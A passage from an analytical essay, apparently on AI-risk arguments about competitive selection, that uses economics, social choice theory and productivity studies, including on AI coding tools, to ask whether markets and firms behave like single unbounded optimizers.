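Schaffer's *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* shows that a firm with market power can outlast profit maximizers by behaving spitefully, which means giving up some profit to cost its rivals more. Suppose three couriers each earn €100,000, and one cuts its prices until it earns €90,000 and the others earn €80,000 each. It now earns less than before but more than its rivals. Here too, selection rewards relative advantage while total profit falls, in this case from €300,000 to €250,000. This might work in a city with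 three couriers, but in a market of thousands one firm could not hurt all its rivals at once.

### What a consistent and unending push requires

Lewontin's conditions, on which Hendrycks relies, guarantee that selection occurs. For selection to continue indefinitely in one direction, a market must meet further conditions, but it doesn't need agents with unlimited goals. Pricing agents that each do one small job and shut down can satisfy all of these conditions.

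Selection depends on lasting differences between firms. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) finds that selection is certain to raise average fitness only if mutation rates are very low. In the example of vans growing at 10 and 2 percent, suppose that each year a fraction μ of the faster vans slip back to the slower policy, because a manager leaves or someone copies the software badly. The share p of faster vans then changes at the rate 0.08p(1 − p) − μp, and settles where 1 − p equals μ/0.08. If 2 percent slip back each year, the better policy levels off at 75 percent of the vans, so average growth would fall in a market that began with 90 percent. If more than 8 percent slip back, the better policy dies out. Slippage should be lower with software, since a company can copy a pricing agent exactly, whereas a good manager's habits are hard to pass on. Agents that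 redesigned themselves every week would lose some of that advantage. But a market with perfect copying and no new variants would stop at the best policy it already had, so selection can keep improving policies indefinitely only if new ones keep appearing and firms reliably copy the ones that work.

Rewards must also stay stable long enough for the favoured policy to spread. An advantage of eight points a year took 29 years to turn an even split into ten to one. In that time fuel prices, customers' tastes and the law will all change, perhaps several times, and each change may favour a different policy. Policies with larger advantages spread faster, so they need less stability. Cheap delivery is probably as stable a target as a market ever offers, and more stable than a preference for one style of advertising, because customers wanted it a century ago and will presumably keep wanting it.

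Selection also requires firms that do badly to shrink, which happens only if they face *hard budget limits*, meaning that nobody covers their losses indefinitely. A courier whose parent company pays its debts can go on spending €4.50 a parcel for as long as the parent keeps paying. Blume and Easley's mistaken investors have the same effect. Wide differences in productivity between firms in the same industry suggest that these limits are often loose.

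Finally, the reward must have no ceiling, so that doing better always earns more. If a hospital pays a fixed fee for any parcel that arrives by six, a courier earns nothing extra by arriving at five, and selection does not favour a policy that achieves this. Competition on price is different because the reward depends on how a firm's price compares with its rivals' prices. Being five cents cheaper wins customers at €4.00 a parcel and would win them again at €3.00. Costs cannot fall below zero, and a city has only so many parcels, but selection would still favour the cheapest firm at that limit. A legal minimum price would stop the couriers from undercutting one another, but each would still keep whatever it saved on vans and drivers, so the pressure on costs would continue.

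## How closely firms and public agencies come to maximizing

Competition does not push every firm as far as it could go. If it did, two factories in the same industry would get about the same output from the same labour, machines and materials. The economist Chad Syverson (2010), in *What Determines Productivity?*, compared American plants within narrowly defined industries and found that, on average, the plant at the 90th percentile of productivity made 1.92 times as much as the plant at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. In India the ratio was more than 5 to 1.

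These gaps close slowly. A plant typically keeps 60 to 80 percent of its productivity lead or lag from one year to the next, and at that rate 8 to 33 percent of it would remain after five years. Syverson reports that less productive plants are more likely to shut down in virtually every country and industry that economists have examined. So selection acts on firms, but slowly enough that many poor performers are in business at any time.

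Some of the gap reflects how productivity is measured rather than waste. Economists calculate productivity as the output that measured inputs do not explain, which Syverson calls "in some ways a measure of our ignorance". A plant with unusually skilled workers can look efficient because the data include only the number of workers. Most data also record revenue instead of quantities, so a plant that charges high prices because it has no local rival looks efficient too. To find out whether firms are missing profits they could earn, researchers have to change how the firms work and observe the results.

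### An experiment in Indian weaving mills

Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues began such an experiment in 2008 with 17 textile firms near Mumbai (*Do Management Interventions Last?*, 2018). The firms had about 270 employees each and had been in business for 20 years on average. Nearly all the plants that were to receive help recorded defects in their cloth, but only 29 percent looked at the records daily, and none had a standard system for acting on them.

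Consultants spent a month studying plants at every firm and recommended 38 practices that are standard in American, European and Japanese factories. At randomly chosen firms, they stayed for four more months to help managers adopt the practices. The share of the practices in use rose by 38 percentage points at the plants that got this help and by 12 points at the plants that received only the recommendations. Output at the helped plants rose by 9.4 percent relative to the others, and productivity by 16.6 percent. Bloom and colleagues estimate that annual profits roughly doubled, rising by about $325,000 per plant.

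The owners had not done this years earlier because, according to IPA's *Impact of Management Consulting on Firm Productivity in India*, many did not believe that the more common practices would raise profits, and had often never heard of the others. *Does Management Matter?*, the researchers' first paper on the experiment, adds that competition had not forced badly managed firms out of business. But ignorance can't be the whole explanation, since the comparison plants received the same recommendations in writing and still adopted few of them.

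When the researchers returned in 2017, the plants that had received the extra help had lost about 40 percent of their gain in management practices. Practices tended to lapse when a plant manager left or the directors were busy. Even so, output per worker was 35 percent higher than in the comparison group. The firms had copied many of the practices among their own plants, but few had spread to other firms.

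Evidence from seventeen family firms in one industry can't show how every market works, but management matters in richer economies too. Using American data, Bloom et al. (2019) found that management practices account for more than 20 percent of the variation in productivity, at least as much as research spending or information technology. The weaving mills also lacked rivals that reliably copied what worked, and selection can't improve a whole market without such rivals.

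### Slack

*Slack* is the gap between what an organization achieves and what it could achieve with the same resources. Richard Cyert and James March made it central to *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), which describes a firm as a coalition of owners, managers, workers, suppliers and customers, each of whom needs a certain payment to stay. Slack is whatever the firm pays them beyond that. If a driver at a courier company would stay for €2,800 a month and earns €3,000, the extra €200 is slack. A dividend larger than shareholders would settle for and a budget that lets a department grow without anyone asking why also count as slack.

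Slack builds up in good years, when a firm's income grows faster than its members' demands, and the firm can cut it to survive bad years. Cyert and March also argued that managers look for better methods mainly when results fall below a target. A firm that meets its targets may therefore overlook large savings for years, much as Simon's house seller stops looking after the first acceptable offer.

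In *Allocative Efficiency vs. "X-Efficiency"* (1966), Harvey Leibenstein argued that economists had worried too much about resources going to the wrong industries and too little about how poorly firms used the resources they had. An employment contract cannot specify how hard or how carefully someone will work, and nobody has a complete description of the best way to run a plant. He cited two oil refineries in Egypt, less than half a mile apart. For many years, one produced nearly twice as much per worker as the other, until new managers took over the worse one and quickly improved it with the same staff.

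George Stigler objected in 1976 that people who take it easy at work are getting something they want, so nothing is wasted and everyone is still maximizing, with leisure as one of their goals. But the claim that matters here is that firms maximize profit or output, and a firm whose members each pursue their own comfort does not.

Large, well-run companies also fall short of maximizing profit. In *Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains*, Stefano DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2019) examined sales records from American supermarkets, drugstores and general retailers. Most chains charged nearly the same price for a product in all their stores, even though local incomes and the number of nearby competitors varied widely. They estimated how strongly customers at each store reacted to prices, then used this to estimate the most profitable prices. The median chain gave up about $16 million a year by charging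 uniform prices instead.

When asked why chains charge uniform prices, people in the industry often cited managers' inertia and worries about the brand's image. Uniform prices may also raise profits in a way the benchmark leaves out, because a chain that refuses to cut prices town by town gives its rivals less reason to start local price wars. Differences in average prices between chains were broadly what profit maximization would predict, so the chains seem to have set their general price levels well but not bothered to adjust them locally.

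### Taking pressure away and adding it

If slack exists because nobody forces managers to remove it, it should grow when pressure on them weakens. In *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003) tested this using laws that made hostile takeovers harder, which 30 American states passed between 1985 and 1991. In a hostile takeover, an outsider buys a company against its managers' wishes, and the managers may well lose their jobs.

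A law of this kind protects every firm incorporated in the state, wherever its factories are. Bertrand and Mullainathan could therefore compare two plants in New York, one owned by a company incorporated in Delaware and the other by a company incorporated in California, before and after Delaware passed its law in 1988. Both plants faced the same local economy, but only the Delaware company's managers had gained new protection.

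At the protected firms, production workers' wages rose by about 1 percent and white-collar wages by about 4 percent. The firms opened new plants at a rate about 2 percentage points lower, down from nearly 7 percent a year. They also closed fewer old plants, so their overall size did not change much. Return on capital fell by about 0.8 of a percentage point, and their productivity ranking fell by a little more than one percentile.

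When the threat of takeover weakened, managers mostly avoided difficult decisions, which Bertrand and Mullainathan call "the quiet life", rather than building empires as some economists had expected. This suggests that much of a firm's drive comes from outside pressure, which matters for the fear that competing firms add up to an unbounded optimizer. The effects were modest, however, perhaps because the firms still had to satisfy customers and repay debts.

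Competition seems to discipline managers much as the threat of takeover does. Giroud and Mueller studied the same laws in *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?* and found that they hurt performance only where competition was weak. Return on assets fell by 1.5 percentage points in the most concentrated fifth of industries, while the effect in highly competitive industries was close to zero. Wages and overheads also rose only where competition was weak.

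Increased competition can raise productivity sharply. For nearly a century, iron ore producers around the Great Lakes had sold to local steelmakers without foreign competition. In the early 1980s, Brazilian mines offered to deliver ore to Chicago at much lower prices. James Schmitz (2005) found that labour productivity in the American and Canadian mines had barely changed in the previous decade, but then doubled within a few years. Most of the gain came from changes in work practices, such as ending overstaffing. The mines could have made these changes earlier, but their managers and unions had little reason to.

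Competition also removes weak firms. Ready-mixed concrete hardens too quickly to travel far, so each town is nearly a separate market. Syverson (2004) found that plants in denser markets, where builders had more suppliers to choose from, were more productive on average and varied less in productivity.

So stronger competition narrows the gaps, but it has not closed them even in American manufacturing, where the ratio is 1.92 and many plants have faced competitors for decades. The iron mines are the more worrying case for anyone who fears the market as an optimizer, because they show how much slack a firm can lose once its survival is at stake. That slack included jobs that the miners presumably valued.

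### Agencies without competitors

William Niskanen argued in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971) that the head of a public agency will try to make its budget as large as possible, because salary, reputation, power and patronage all tend to rise with it. The head can succeed because the legislature that funds the agency knows much less than its staff about what the work costs. On this account the agency has a goal of its own, although one might expect it to have more slack than any firm because it usually has no rivals and cannot keep a profit.

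Suppose a city council values the first food inspection of the year at €999.50 and each further one at €1 less, and every inspection costs €600. The council would do best to buy 400, because each one after that is worth less than it costs. They would be worth €320,000 and cost €240,000. But only the inspection office knows the true cost, and it offers the council 800 inspections for €480,000 or none at all. The 800 are worth exactly €480,000 to the council, so it has no reason to refuse. The office ends up twice as large as it should be, and the council loses the €80,000 net benefit it would have had from 400 inspections.

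Niskanen's agency consistently tries to grow, but even here the growth stops, because the council that funds it will not pay more for the inspections than they are worth to it.

James Q. Wilson, in *Bureaucracy* (1989), doubted that agency heads care about size as much as Niskanen supposed. In his view, they often care more about autonomy, meaning a clear task that no other agency shares and few outsiders interfere with. J. Edgar Hoover, for example, kept the Federal Bureau of Investigation out of drug enforcement for years. The work would have brought money and staff, but it would also have exposed his agents to bribes and the bureau to blame for a problem it could not solve.

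Patrick Dunleavy made a different objection in *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice* (1991). Much of an agency's budget passes through to contractors, benefit claimants or local governments, and a senior official gains little from a larger pension bill. Dunleavy argued that senior officials would rather shape their agency into a small, prestigious unit that advises ministers, and hand routine work to others. The British government began doing something like this in 1988, moving most civil servants into separate executive agencies. Budget-maximizing officials should have fought the change harder than senior officials did, although the politicians in charge also wanted it.

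The evidence is mixed, but it does not favour Niskanen's original model. Officials commonly ask for larger budgets, as his theory predicts, but they have less to gain personally than it assumes. Ronald Johnson and Gary Libecap (1989) found little connection between the growth of American federal agencies and their employees' salaries. Niskanen later put more weight on the discretionary budget, the difference between what an agency receives and the least it could spend to do its work. This difference is slack, and an agency head who wants more of it has a reason to hold output down.

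Wilson's account implies that an agency that wants to be left alone may have no interest in growing and still fight any reform that threatens its independence. An organization can therefore resist correction without optimizing relentlessly, and the inefficiency of bureaucracies is little evidence that they are easy to redirect.

### Whether AI removes the slack

Much of this slack comes from human limits. The weavers did not know about better practices or did not trust them, retail managers did not want to set thousands of local prices, and protected executives avoided the trouble of opening and closing plants. A pricing agent can set all those local prices, and an AI adviser could give any mill owner the consultants' 38 recommendations for almost nothing. But the comparison plants in Mumbai had the recommendations and mostly ignored them, so cheap advice alone may not change much.

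*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized business software firm whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output within twelve months using AI. The firm measured output by the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues review before the company adopts them. It placed no limit on spending for commercial AI coding tools. The data cover 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

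The firm reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier work and with coworkers whose use of AI had not changed. Their main estimate is that adopting and using AI multiplied output by 1.46. The rest of the increase reached everyone at about the same time. It may also have come from AI, for example through automated reviewers, but the data cannot show this.

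The order itself had little immediate effect. A developer's output rose by about 12 percent when they started using AI and kept rising with use. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, but this may be because busy developers used AI more. In code repositories created before 2022, the gain was about 12 percent and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Developers within a single firm therefore still varied a good deal, despite a public target and free tools.

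The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers do not appear to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The company's difficulty was checking the work. Pull requests increased by a factor of 3.1 and reviewers by only 1.5, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39 to 21 percent. Automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

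Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work further, until the software reached its users. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each one who adopted AI with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier. The table shows how much each kind of output grew after developers adopted the available AI tools.

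| Output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180 percent and releases by 30 percent. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the 180 percent includes the work of autonomous agents, which cannot release software themselves. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not calculate these agents' effect on releases. Without the agents, commits rose by about 140 percent, still far more than releases. The two studies are also compatible. He and colleagues counted pull requests, which come between commits and releases, and did not measure how much the added code was worth to customers.

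### Why a faster part need not make a faster whole

A courier's routing agent that plans tomorrow's deliveries in one minute instead of ten doesn't get the vans out any earlier if loading them takes until seven in the morning. In software, someone has to decide what to build, then test, review and release it, and faster coding mostly makes the queue for these steps longer.

Demirer and colleagues express this through the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can take the place of another. At zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions. They estimate a value of 0.25 between AI's output at one stage and human effort at the next, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for a reviewer's time. Let A be the amount of AI output and H the amount of human effort, and set both to 1 at the start. If the two have equal weight, the amount of finished work is

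Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The power of −3 follows from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3. If A doubles and H stays the same, Y rises by 21 percent. If A rises tenfold, Y rises by 26 percent, and further increases in A barely raise it. Doubling both inputs doubles Y. The equal weights are illustrative, but this ceiling on Y exists with any weights as long as people do part of the work and the elasticity is below 1. A chain of several such stages can lose some of the gain at each stage.

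Customers can be another bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues found that more new applications appeared on most of the four marketplaces they examined, but total use of new applications in the first three months after release did not rise on any of them. Either the extra applications were poor or people had not found them yet. Similarly, a courier that halved the cost of planning its routes would not have more parcels to deliver as a result.

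Outside programming, too, AI has raised the quantity of work more clearly than its final value. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2025) randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with another person or with an AI agent on advertisements for a think tank. The pairs with AI made 50 percent more advertisements per worker and wrote better text, but the human pairs produced better images. Axios' *AI boosts productivity for workers but could hurt them long-term, study finds* (2026) describes an eight-month study of an American technology company with about 200 workers, where AI made people more productive without giving them less to do. Employers may come to expect the higher output, which could lead to burnout. If so, the workers' targets rise as the couriers' did, and the time AI saves does not become slack.

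These results count against the idea that AI has already brought firms close to maximizing. They are weaker evidence about the future, because the bottleneck is mostly human work, which companies can also give to AI. The software firm did this when it let automated reviewers do part of its checking. Many of the steps that slow a company down are also the steps where a person checks its agents' work. If a courier manager reads each routing plan before the vans leave, for example, that limits how often the company can change its routes, and a firm that wants the full benefit of a faster agent has a reason to drop the manager's review.

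The strength of that reason depends on how much harm mistakes do and how soon they appear. At the software firm, the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise as human review decreased, so managers saw little immediate reason to restore it. He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects and is a poor guide to how hard the code will be to maintain. If those problems appear years later, the firm may discover that some of the review it cut had been useful.

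## Whether a collective has one consistent objective

If AI agents took over the steps where people now slow a company down, each company could pursue its own aims harder. The market as a whole would resemble a single maximizer only if those separate aims combined into one aim. Drexler replied that there is no canonical way to add up the utilities of different agents. Economists and political theorists have studied exact versions of this problem, and they have also found cases in which a group behaves as if it had one goal.

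### Majorities that go in circles

Suppose the board of one courier company has three directors. They can spend next year's money on electric vans, a night service or lower prices, and they rank the three plans as follows.

| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Vans | Night service | Lower prices |
| Ben | Night service | Lower prices | Vans |
| Carla | Lower prices | Vans | Night service |

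Each director's preferences are consistent. But Ana and Carla prefer vans to the night service, Ana and Ben prefer the night service to lower prices, and Ben and Carla prefer lower prices to vans, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785.

A board like this can lose money. Suppose each change of plan costs €1,000 in consultants' fees, and every director thinks moving to a better plan is worth more than that. Starting from vans, one majority votes to switch to lower prices, another to switch to the night service, and a third to go back to vans. The board has spent €3,000 to return to its original plan. The chair can also decide the outcome by choosing the order of the votes. If the board compares vans with the night service first, lower prices win in the second round. If it starts with the night service and lower prices, vans win.

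A group can avoid such cycles and have a consistent aim if its members disagree along a single scale. If the directors only had to decide how many vans to buy, for example, each would probably have a favourite number and like other numbers less the further they were from it. The middle favourite would then beat any other number in a majority vote.

### What buyers want in total

Adding up customers' purchases in a market causes trouble similar to adding up votes. The mathematician Donald Saari proved one theorem about elections and another about market demand, both with the same kind of conclusion, that "anything can happen".

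Two customers are enough to show this. A bakery and a restaurant each spend €12 a day on deliveries. The bakery buys six morning deliveries first and spends the rest on evening ones. The restaurant buys six evening deliveries first and spends the rest on morning ones. On Monday a morning delivery costs €2 and an evening one €1, and on Tuesday the prices are reversed.

| | Bakery buys | Restaurant buys | Together |
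|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 6 morning | 3 morning, 6 evening | 9 morning, 6 evening |
| Tuesday | 6 morning, 3 evening | 6 evening | 6 morning, 9 evening |

On Monday the two businesses spend €24 between them, though Tuesday's deliveries would have cost only €21. If they were a single buyer, you would conclude that the buyer prefers Monday's combination. But on Tuesday, when Monday's combination would cost only €21, they buy Tuesday's instead. They also buy more of whichever delivery is more expensive. No consistent buyer would behave like this, although both businesses follow a sensible rule.

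Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed in the 1970s how general the problem is. *What a Difference a Sum (∑) Makes* (2012) traces their theorems to the older question of whether an individual's pattern of purchases could come from maximizing a utility function. The three economists asked the same question about a whole market's *excess demand*, the amount people want of each good minus the amount they already own.

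Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, explains that if every buyer is an ordinary consistent maximizer, total excess demand has three properties: it changes without jumps as prices change, the value of what people want to buy equals the value of what they offer in exchange, and only relative prices matter. Debreu proved that it need not have any others, because some group of such buyers will produce any function with these three properties, at least as long as no price gets too close to zero.

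Kirman criticized economists for modelling an economy as one "representative" person who maximizes utility. He wrote that there is "simply no direct relation between individual and collective behavior". He and a colleague had proved that total demand can be arbitrarily irregular even when everyone has the same preferences and almost the same income. So if every customer in the city let a copy of the same AI model do the shopping, their combined purchases could still fail to look like those of one buyer.

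Kirman also describes an example in which a representative person does exist and always chooses what the group chooses, but prefers situation A to situation B, while every member of the group prefers B. So even when a market behaves as if it had a goal, satisfying that goal better may leave all its members worse off.

These theorems describe what could happen, but real markets are often more orderly. Kirman reports that differences between people can make total demand more regular. In one result, total demand behaves well if preferences vary widely enough, even if people do no more than stay within their budgets, which recalls Becker's shops that spent at random. But this regularity has limits. *Can a Representative-Agent Model Represent a Heterogeneous-Agent Economy?* (An, Chang and Kim, 2008) simulates an economy of varied households that cannot fully insure themselves. A single household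 standing in for all of them would need odd or unstable preferences, and economists often find the same with US data.

This undermines any argument that a market must act like a maximizer because the people in it do, but it is much weaker evidence that a market has no direction. The bakery and the restaurant want different deliveries, but both want to pay less, and that is enough to favour the cheaper courier.

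Owners who share a company can also be inconsistent over time as a group. Suppose one shareholder values a euro next year at 90 cents and another values it at 50 cents, each applies the same discount to every further year, and the company gives their views equal weight. Offered €100 now or €120 in a year, it takes the €100, because the later sum is worth only €84 to them on average. Offered €100 in ten years or €120 in eleven, it chooses the €120, because the impatient shareholder puts almost no value on either sum and the patient one's preference decides. If the company reconsiders after ten years, it will switch to the €100.

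Jackson and Yariv had already proved that adding up the preferences of people who discount at different steady rates produces group preferences that reverse over time. *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents* (Jackson and Yariv, 2018) extends this result to most of the utility functions that economists use. The theorem is narrower than the title suggests, because it requires the representative to have the same type of preferences as the people represented. A company can also avoid the reversal and have a consistent objective by putting one manager, with one discount rate, in charge of choosing it.

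### Groups that nobody can exploit

Competition might be expected to remove inconsistency, since a board that keeps paying to return to where it started will run out of money. In AXRP episode 15 (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth recalls applying this thought to financial markets. They are extremely hard to exploit, and some theorems imply that a trading system nobody can pump money out of maximizes expected utility, so he asked what a financial market's utility function is.

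Wentworth argued that, in general, a collective has no consistent objective. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, by Nate Soares, combines a public debate between Wentworth and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky with a later conversation between Wentworth and Soares. In a simplified version of its two-trader example, Alice cares more about peppers and judges what she has by peppers × peppers × mushrooms. Bob cares more about mushrooms and uses peppers × mushrooms × mushrooms. An outsider offers 300 peppers for 50 mushrooms.

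Suppose the two traders own 600 peppers and 100 mushrooms between them. If Alice owns nearly all of these goods, the deal raises her score from about 36 million to about 40.5 million, so she accepts. If Bob owns nearly all of them, the deal would lower his score from about 6 million to about 2.25 million, so he refuses. The total goods and the offer are the same in both cases, but the outcome depends on who owns the goods. No utility function over the market's total peppers and mushrooms could produce both outcomes.

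Wentworth models such a market as a committee in which every member has a veto. The veto protects the committee from exploitation, because if each change must leave someone better off and nobody worse off, no series of changes can lead back to the starting point with less money. Under this rule, Ben would have vetoed any move to vans, Ana any move to lower prices and Carla any move to the night service, so the courier's board would have been safe from exploitation but unable to change its plan.

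Being hard to exploit is therefore a weaker property than having a single objective. A committee whose members have vetoes can pass up a sure gain, which a maximizer never does. Suppose an outsider offers two deals. In one, Alice gives up a pepper and Bob receives two mushrooms. In the other, Alice receives three peppers and Bob gives up two mushrooms. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second, although the two deals together would have left Alice with two more peppers and Bob with as many mushrooms as before.

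Soares replied that competent traders would accept both deals and have Alice hand Bob a pepper, leaving each of them one pepper better off. Traders who value resources will work hard to set up side payments like this, and the more completely they succeed, the more the group acts like one agent. In a comment, Wentworth agreed, at least for markets of fairly intelligent agents, and said it had changed his view considerably. He added that, if so, someone could probably make money by selling contracts that commit traders to such payments. He still doubted that a system that grew out of weak parts would reorganize itself in this way as it became more capable.

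The argument is good, but applying it to the three couriers is uncomfortable. If they compensated one another for every decision that cost one of them money and earned another more, they would maximize their joint profit and form what competition authorities call a cartel. A market lacks a single objective partly because the law forbids many of the deals that would give it one, and partly because such deals are hard to find and enforce. Capable AI agents could make them easier to find and enforce.

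Wentworth later went further and argued, with David Lorell, that agents with gaps in their preferences (pairs of options they neither rank nor consider equally good) will follow plans that are worse than others they could have chosen. For example, a company that can't rank a northern depot against a southern one might trade the northern depot for the southern one, then trade that for a northern depot with one fewer loading bay. If gaps always led to such losses, any group under pressure would have a reason to close them and become a maximizer.

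*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* rejects this with a rule under which the company looks ahead and never picks a plan that is strictly worse than another it could have had. The company may then choose north or south, but it will not end up with the smaller northern depot. The essay proves that an agent that follows this rule avoids sure losses and takes sure gains. It also proves that the agent's choices never come to look as if the gaps in its preferences had closed unless new options turn up, and that even new options close only a limited number of gaps.

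So the pressure on a group to unify is weaker than Wentworth and Lorell thought, at least for a group that can plan. The rule requires somebody to compare whole plans and stick to the one they choose. A company's board can do that, but the couriers' market has nobody who can, so it can keep missing gains until some of its members make a deal.

### A goal that no firm holds

Some markets do behave as if they had one objective, even though the firms in them make no deals. Suppose two couriers in another city each decide how many thousand parcels a day to carry, q₁ and q₂. Customers pay less per parcel when there is more capacity to fill, so the price exceeds the cost of a parcel by 12 − Q euros, where Q = q₁ + q₂. The first courier's daily profit, in thousands of euros, is q₁(12 − q₁ − q₂), and the second's is q₂(12 − q₁ − q₂). Now consider the function

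P = 12(q₁ + q₂) − q₁² − q₂² − q₁q₂

P equals the first courier's profit plus 12q₂ − q₂², which the first courier can't affect. So when the first courier changes its output, P changes by the same amount as its profit. The same is true of the second courier. Any change in output by one courier that raises its own profit therefore also raises P. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley named such a function a *potential* in *Potential Games* (1996).

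In the table, the two couriers start by splitting the output a monopolist would choose, then take turns doing whatever is best for themselves.

| Outputs (q₁, q₂) | First courier's profit | Second courier's profit | Joint profit | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3 | 18 | 18 | 36 | 45 |
| 4.5, 3 | 20.25 | 13.5 | 33.75 | 47.25 |
| 4.5, 3.75 | 16.88 | 14.06 | 30.94 | 47.81 |
| 4.125, 3.75 | 17.02 | 15.47 | 32.48 | 47.95 |
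| 4, 4 (where they settle) | 16 | 16 | 32 | 48 |

P rises at every step and reaches its peak of 48 at four each. Joint profit falls from 36 to 32, so the firms are not maximizing joint profit. They act as if they were maximizing P, although neither firm wants to or needs to know that P exists.

Slade (1994), in *What Does an Oligopoly Maximize?*, worked out when a market with a few firms behaves as if it were maximizing a single function, which she calls a "fictitious" objective. She contrasts this with a monopolist, which maximizes profit, and a fully competitive industry, which behaves as if it were maximizing social welfare, the combined gains of firms and customers. In the courier example, a monopolist would carry 6,000 parcels and a competitive industry 12,000. The two couriers carry 8,000, which is best for neither the owners nor the customers. Slade also shows that if the firms are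 in balance anywhere other than at a peak of the fictitious function, the balance is almost always unstable, so a small disturbance will move them away from it. The function therefore helps predict what the firms will do, even though nobody is trying to maximize it.

Even the competitive case depends on purchases matching what buyers want. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) considers a person whose AI shopping agent has learned their tastes imperfectly from noisy feedback. Every seller may find a buyer at the going price, but the result is no longer guaranteed to be efficient for the person, because the market has responded to the agent's estimate of those tastes.

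By the three tests, the couriers' fictitious objective is fairly harmless. It gives the market a consistent direction, but it has a finite peak, and the firms stop there. They will undo a disturbance. If someone persuades one of them to carry less, both drift back to four. But the city can move the peak. A tax of €3 a parcel lowers the 12 to 9, and each courier then settles at three. The worry about open-ended optimization returns if the firms can also lower their costs. A saving of €3 a parcel raises the 12 to 15 and moves the peak to five each, and nothing in the model rules out further savings.

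Many competitive situations have no potential. Suppose a discount courier earns €10 more a day when it works in the same district as an established rival, because it can poach the rival's customers. The rival earns €10 more when the two are in different districts. Both start in the north. The rival moves south and the discounter follows, then the rival moves back north and the discounter follows again. Each of the four moves gains the mover €10, so a potential would have to be 40 higher than at the start, which is impossible because both firms are back where they began. Like Ana, Ben and Carla, the firms are rational but go round in a circle.

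### Choosing the total first

Engineers can start with the total they want a group of self-interested agents to maximize, then design each agent's reward so that the group pursues it. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *A Survey of Collective Intelligence*, made this a research programme, with uses such as routing messages over a network and controlling groups of satellites.

One obvious method, rewarding every agent with the total, scales badly. Among thousands of agents, each one's effect on the total is too small to distinguish from everyone else's, so no agent can learn which of its actions helped. Wolpert (2003), in *Theory of Collective Intelligence*, looks for rewards that are *factored*, meaning that an agent's own reward rises exactly when the total does, if the other agents' actions stay the same. One of his candidates, the Wonderful Life utility, rewards each agent with the difference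 between the total and what the total would have been without that agent. In many experiments, rewards of this family worked far better than rewarding everyone with the total, sometimes by orders of magnitude.

In the courier example, suppose the chosen total is the two firms' joint profit. The first courier's contribution is joint profit minus what the second would earn alone, or q₁(12 − q₁ − 2q₂). This equals its ordinary profit minus q₁q₂, the profit the other firm loses because of the first courier's parcels. If both firms are rewarded this way, they settle at six thousand parcels between them and earn the maximum joint profit of 36. A cartel could use the scheme as easily as a well-meaning planner could, and customers would pay more under it.

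Bounded agents can amount to a maximizer if someone designs them to, but real economies mostly lack such a designer. Wolpert and Tumer write that one can declare national income to be an economy's total and ask how well people's private rewards serve it, but that an observer defines this total from the outside. They add that rewards based on money will raise some totals and lower others. A market that is good at raising output may therefore be bad at keeping the air clean, and it would be a mistake to call either result the market's purpose.

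### When a group becomes an agent

Companies, unlike markets, have people who try to keep the whole consistent. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some groups are agents in their own right, which form beliefs and aims as a group and act on them. Their argument starts from the *discursive dilemma*, a puzzle similar to Condorcet's paradox but about judgments instead of preferences.

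Suppose the courier's directors agree to start a night service if and only if there is enough demand and the drivers can get enough rest.

| | Enough demand? | Enough rest? | Start the service? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority accepts each of the two reasons, but a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. If the board records the majority's view on every question, it will contradict itself and be unable to act. It could vote only on the reasons and accept what follows, but then the company starts a night service that two of its three directors oppose. Or it could vote only on the conclusion and have no agreed reasons for it.

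List and Pettit conclude that, to stay consistent, a group can't always adopt its members' majority view on each question, because the majority views on different questions can contradict each other. The group needs a procedure for resolving these conflicts, and the procedure can commit it to positions that most members reject, even though people do all of its thinking.

By this standard, a courier company is plausibly an agent because it has a board, accounts, minutes of past decisions and people whose job is to notice when two decisions conflict. The market of three couriers has none of these, and nobody in it tries to reconcile this week's outcome with last week's.

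The same reasoning applies if AI agents replace the directors. One bounded agent judges whether there is enough demand, another checks whether the drivers have had enough rest, and a short program starts the night service if both answer yes. Neither agent considers whether to start the service, and each shuts down after answering. The company still follows a consistent policy, which an inspector would find in the program that combines the answers. The policy is therefore easier to correct than a goal spread across many firms, as long as someone still reads the program.

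### Ability without a goal

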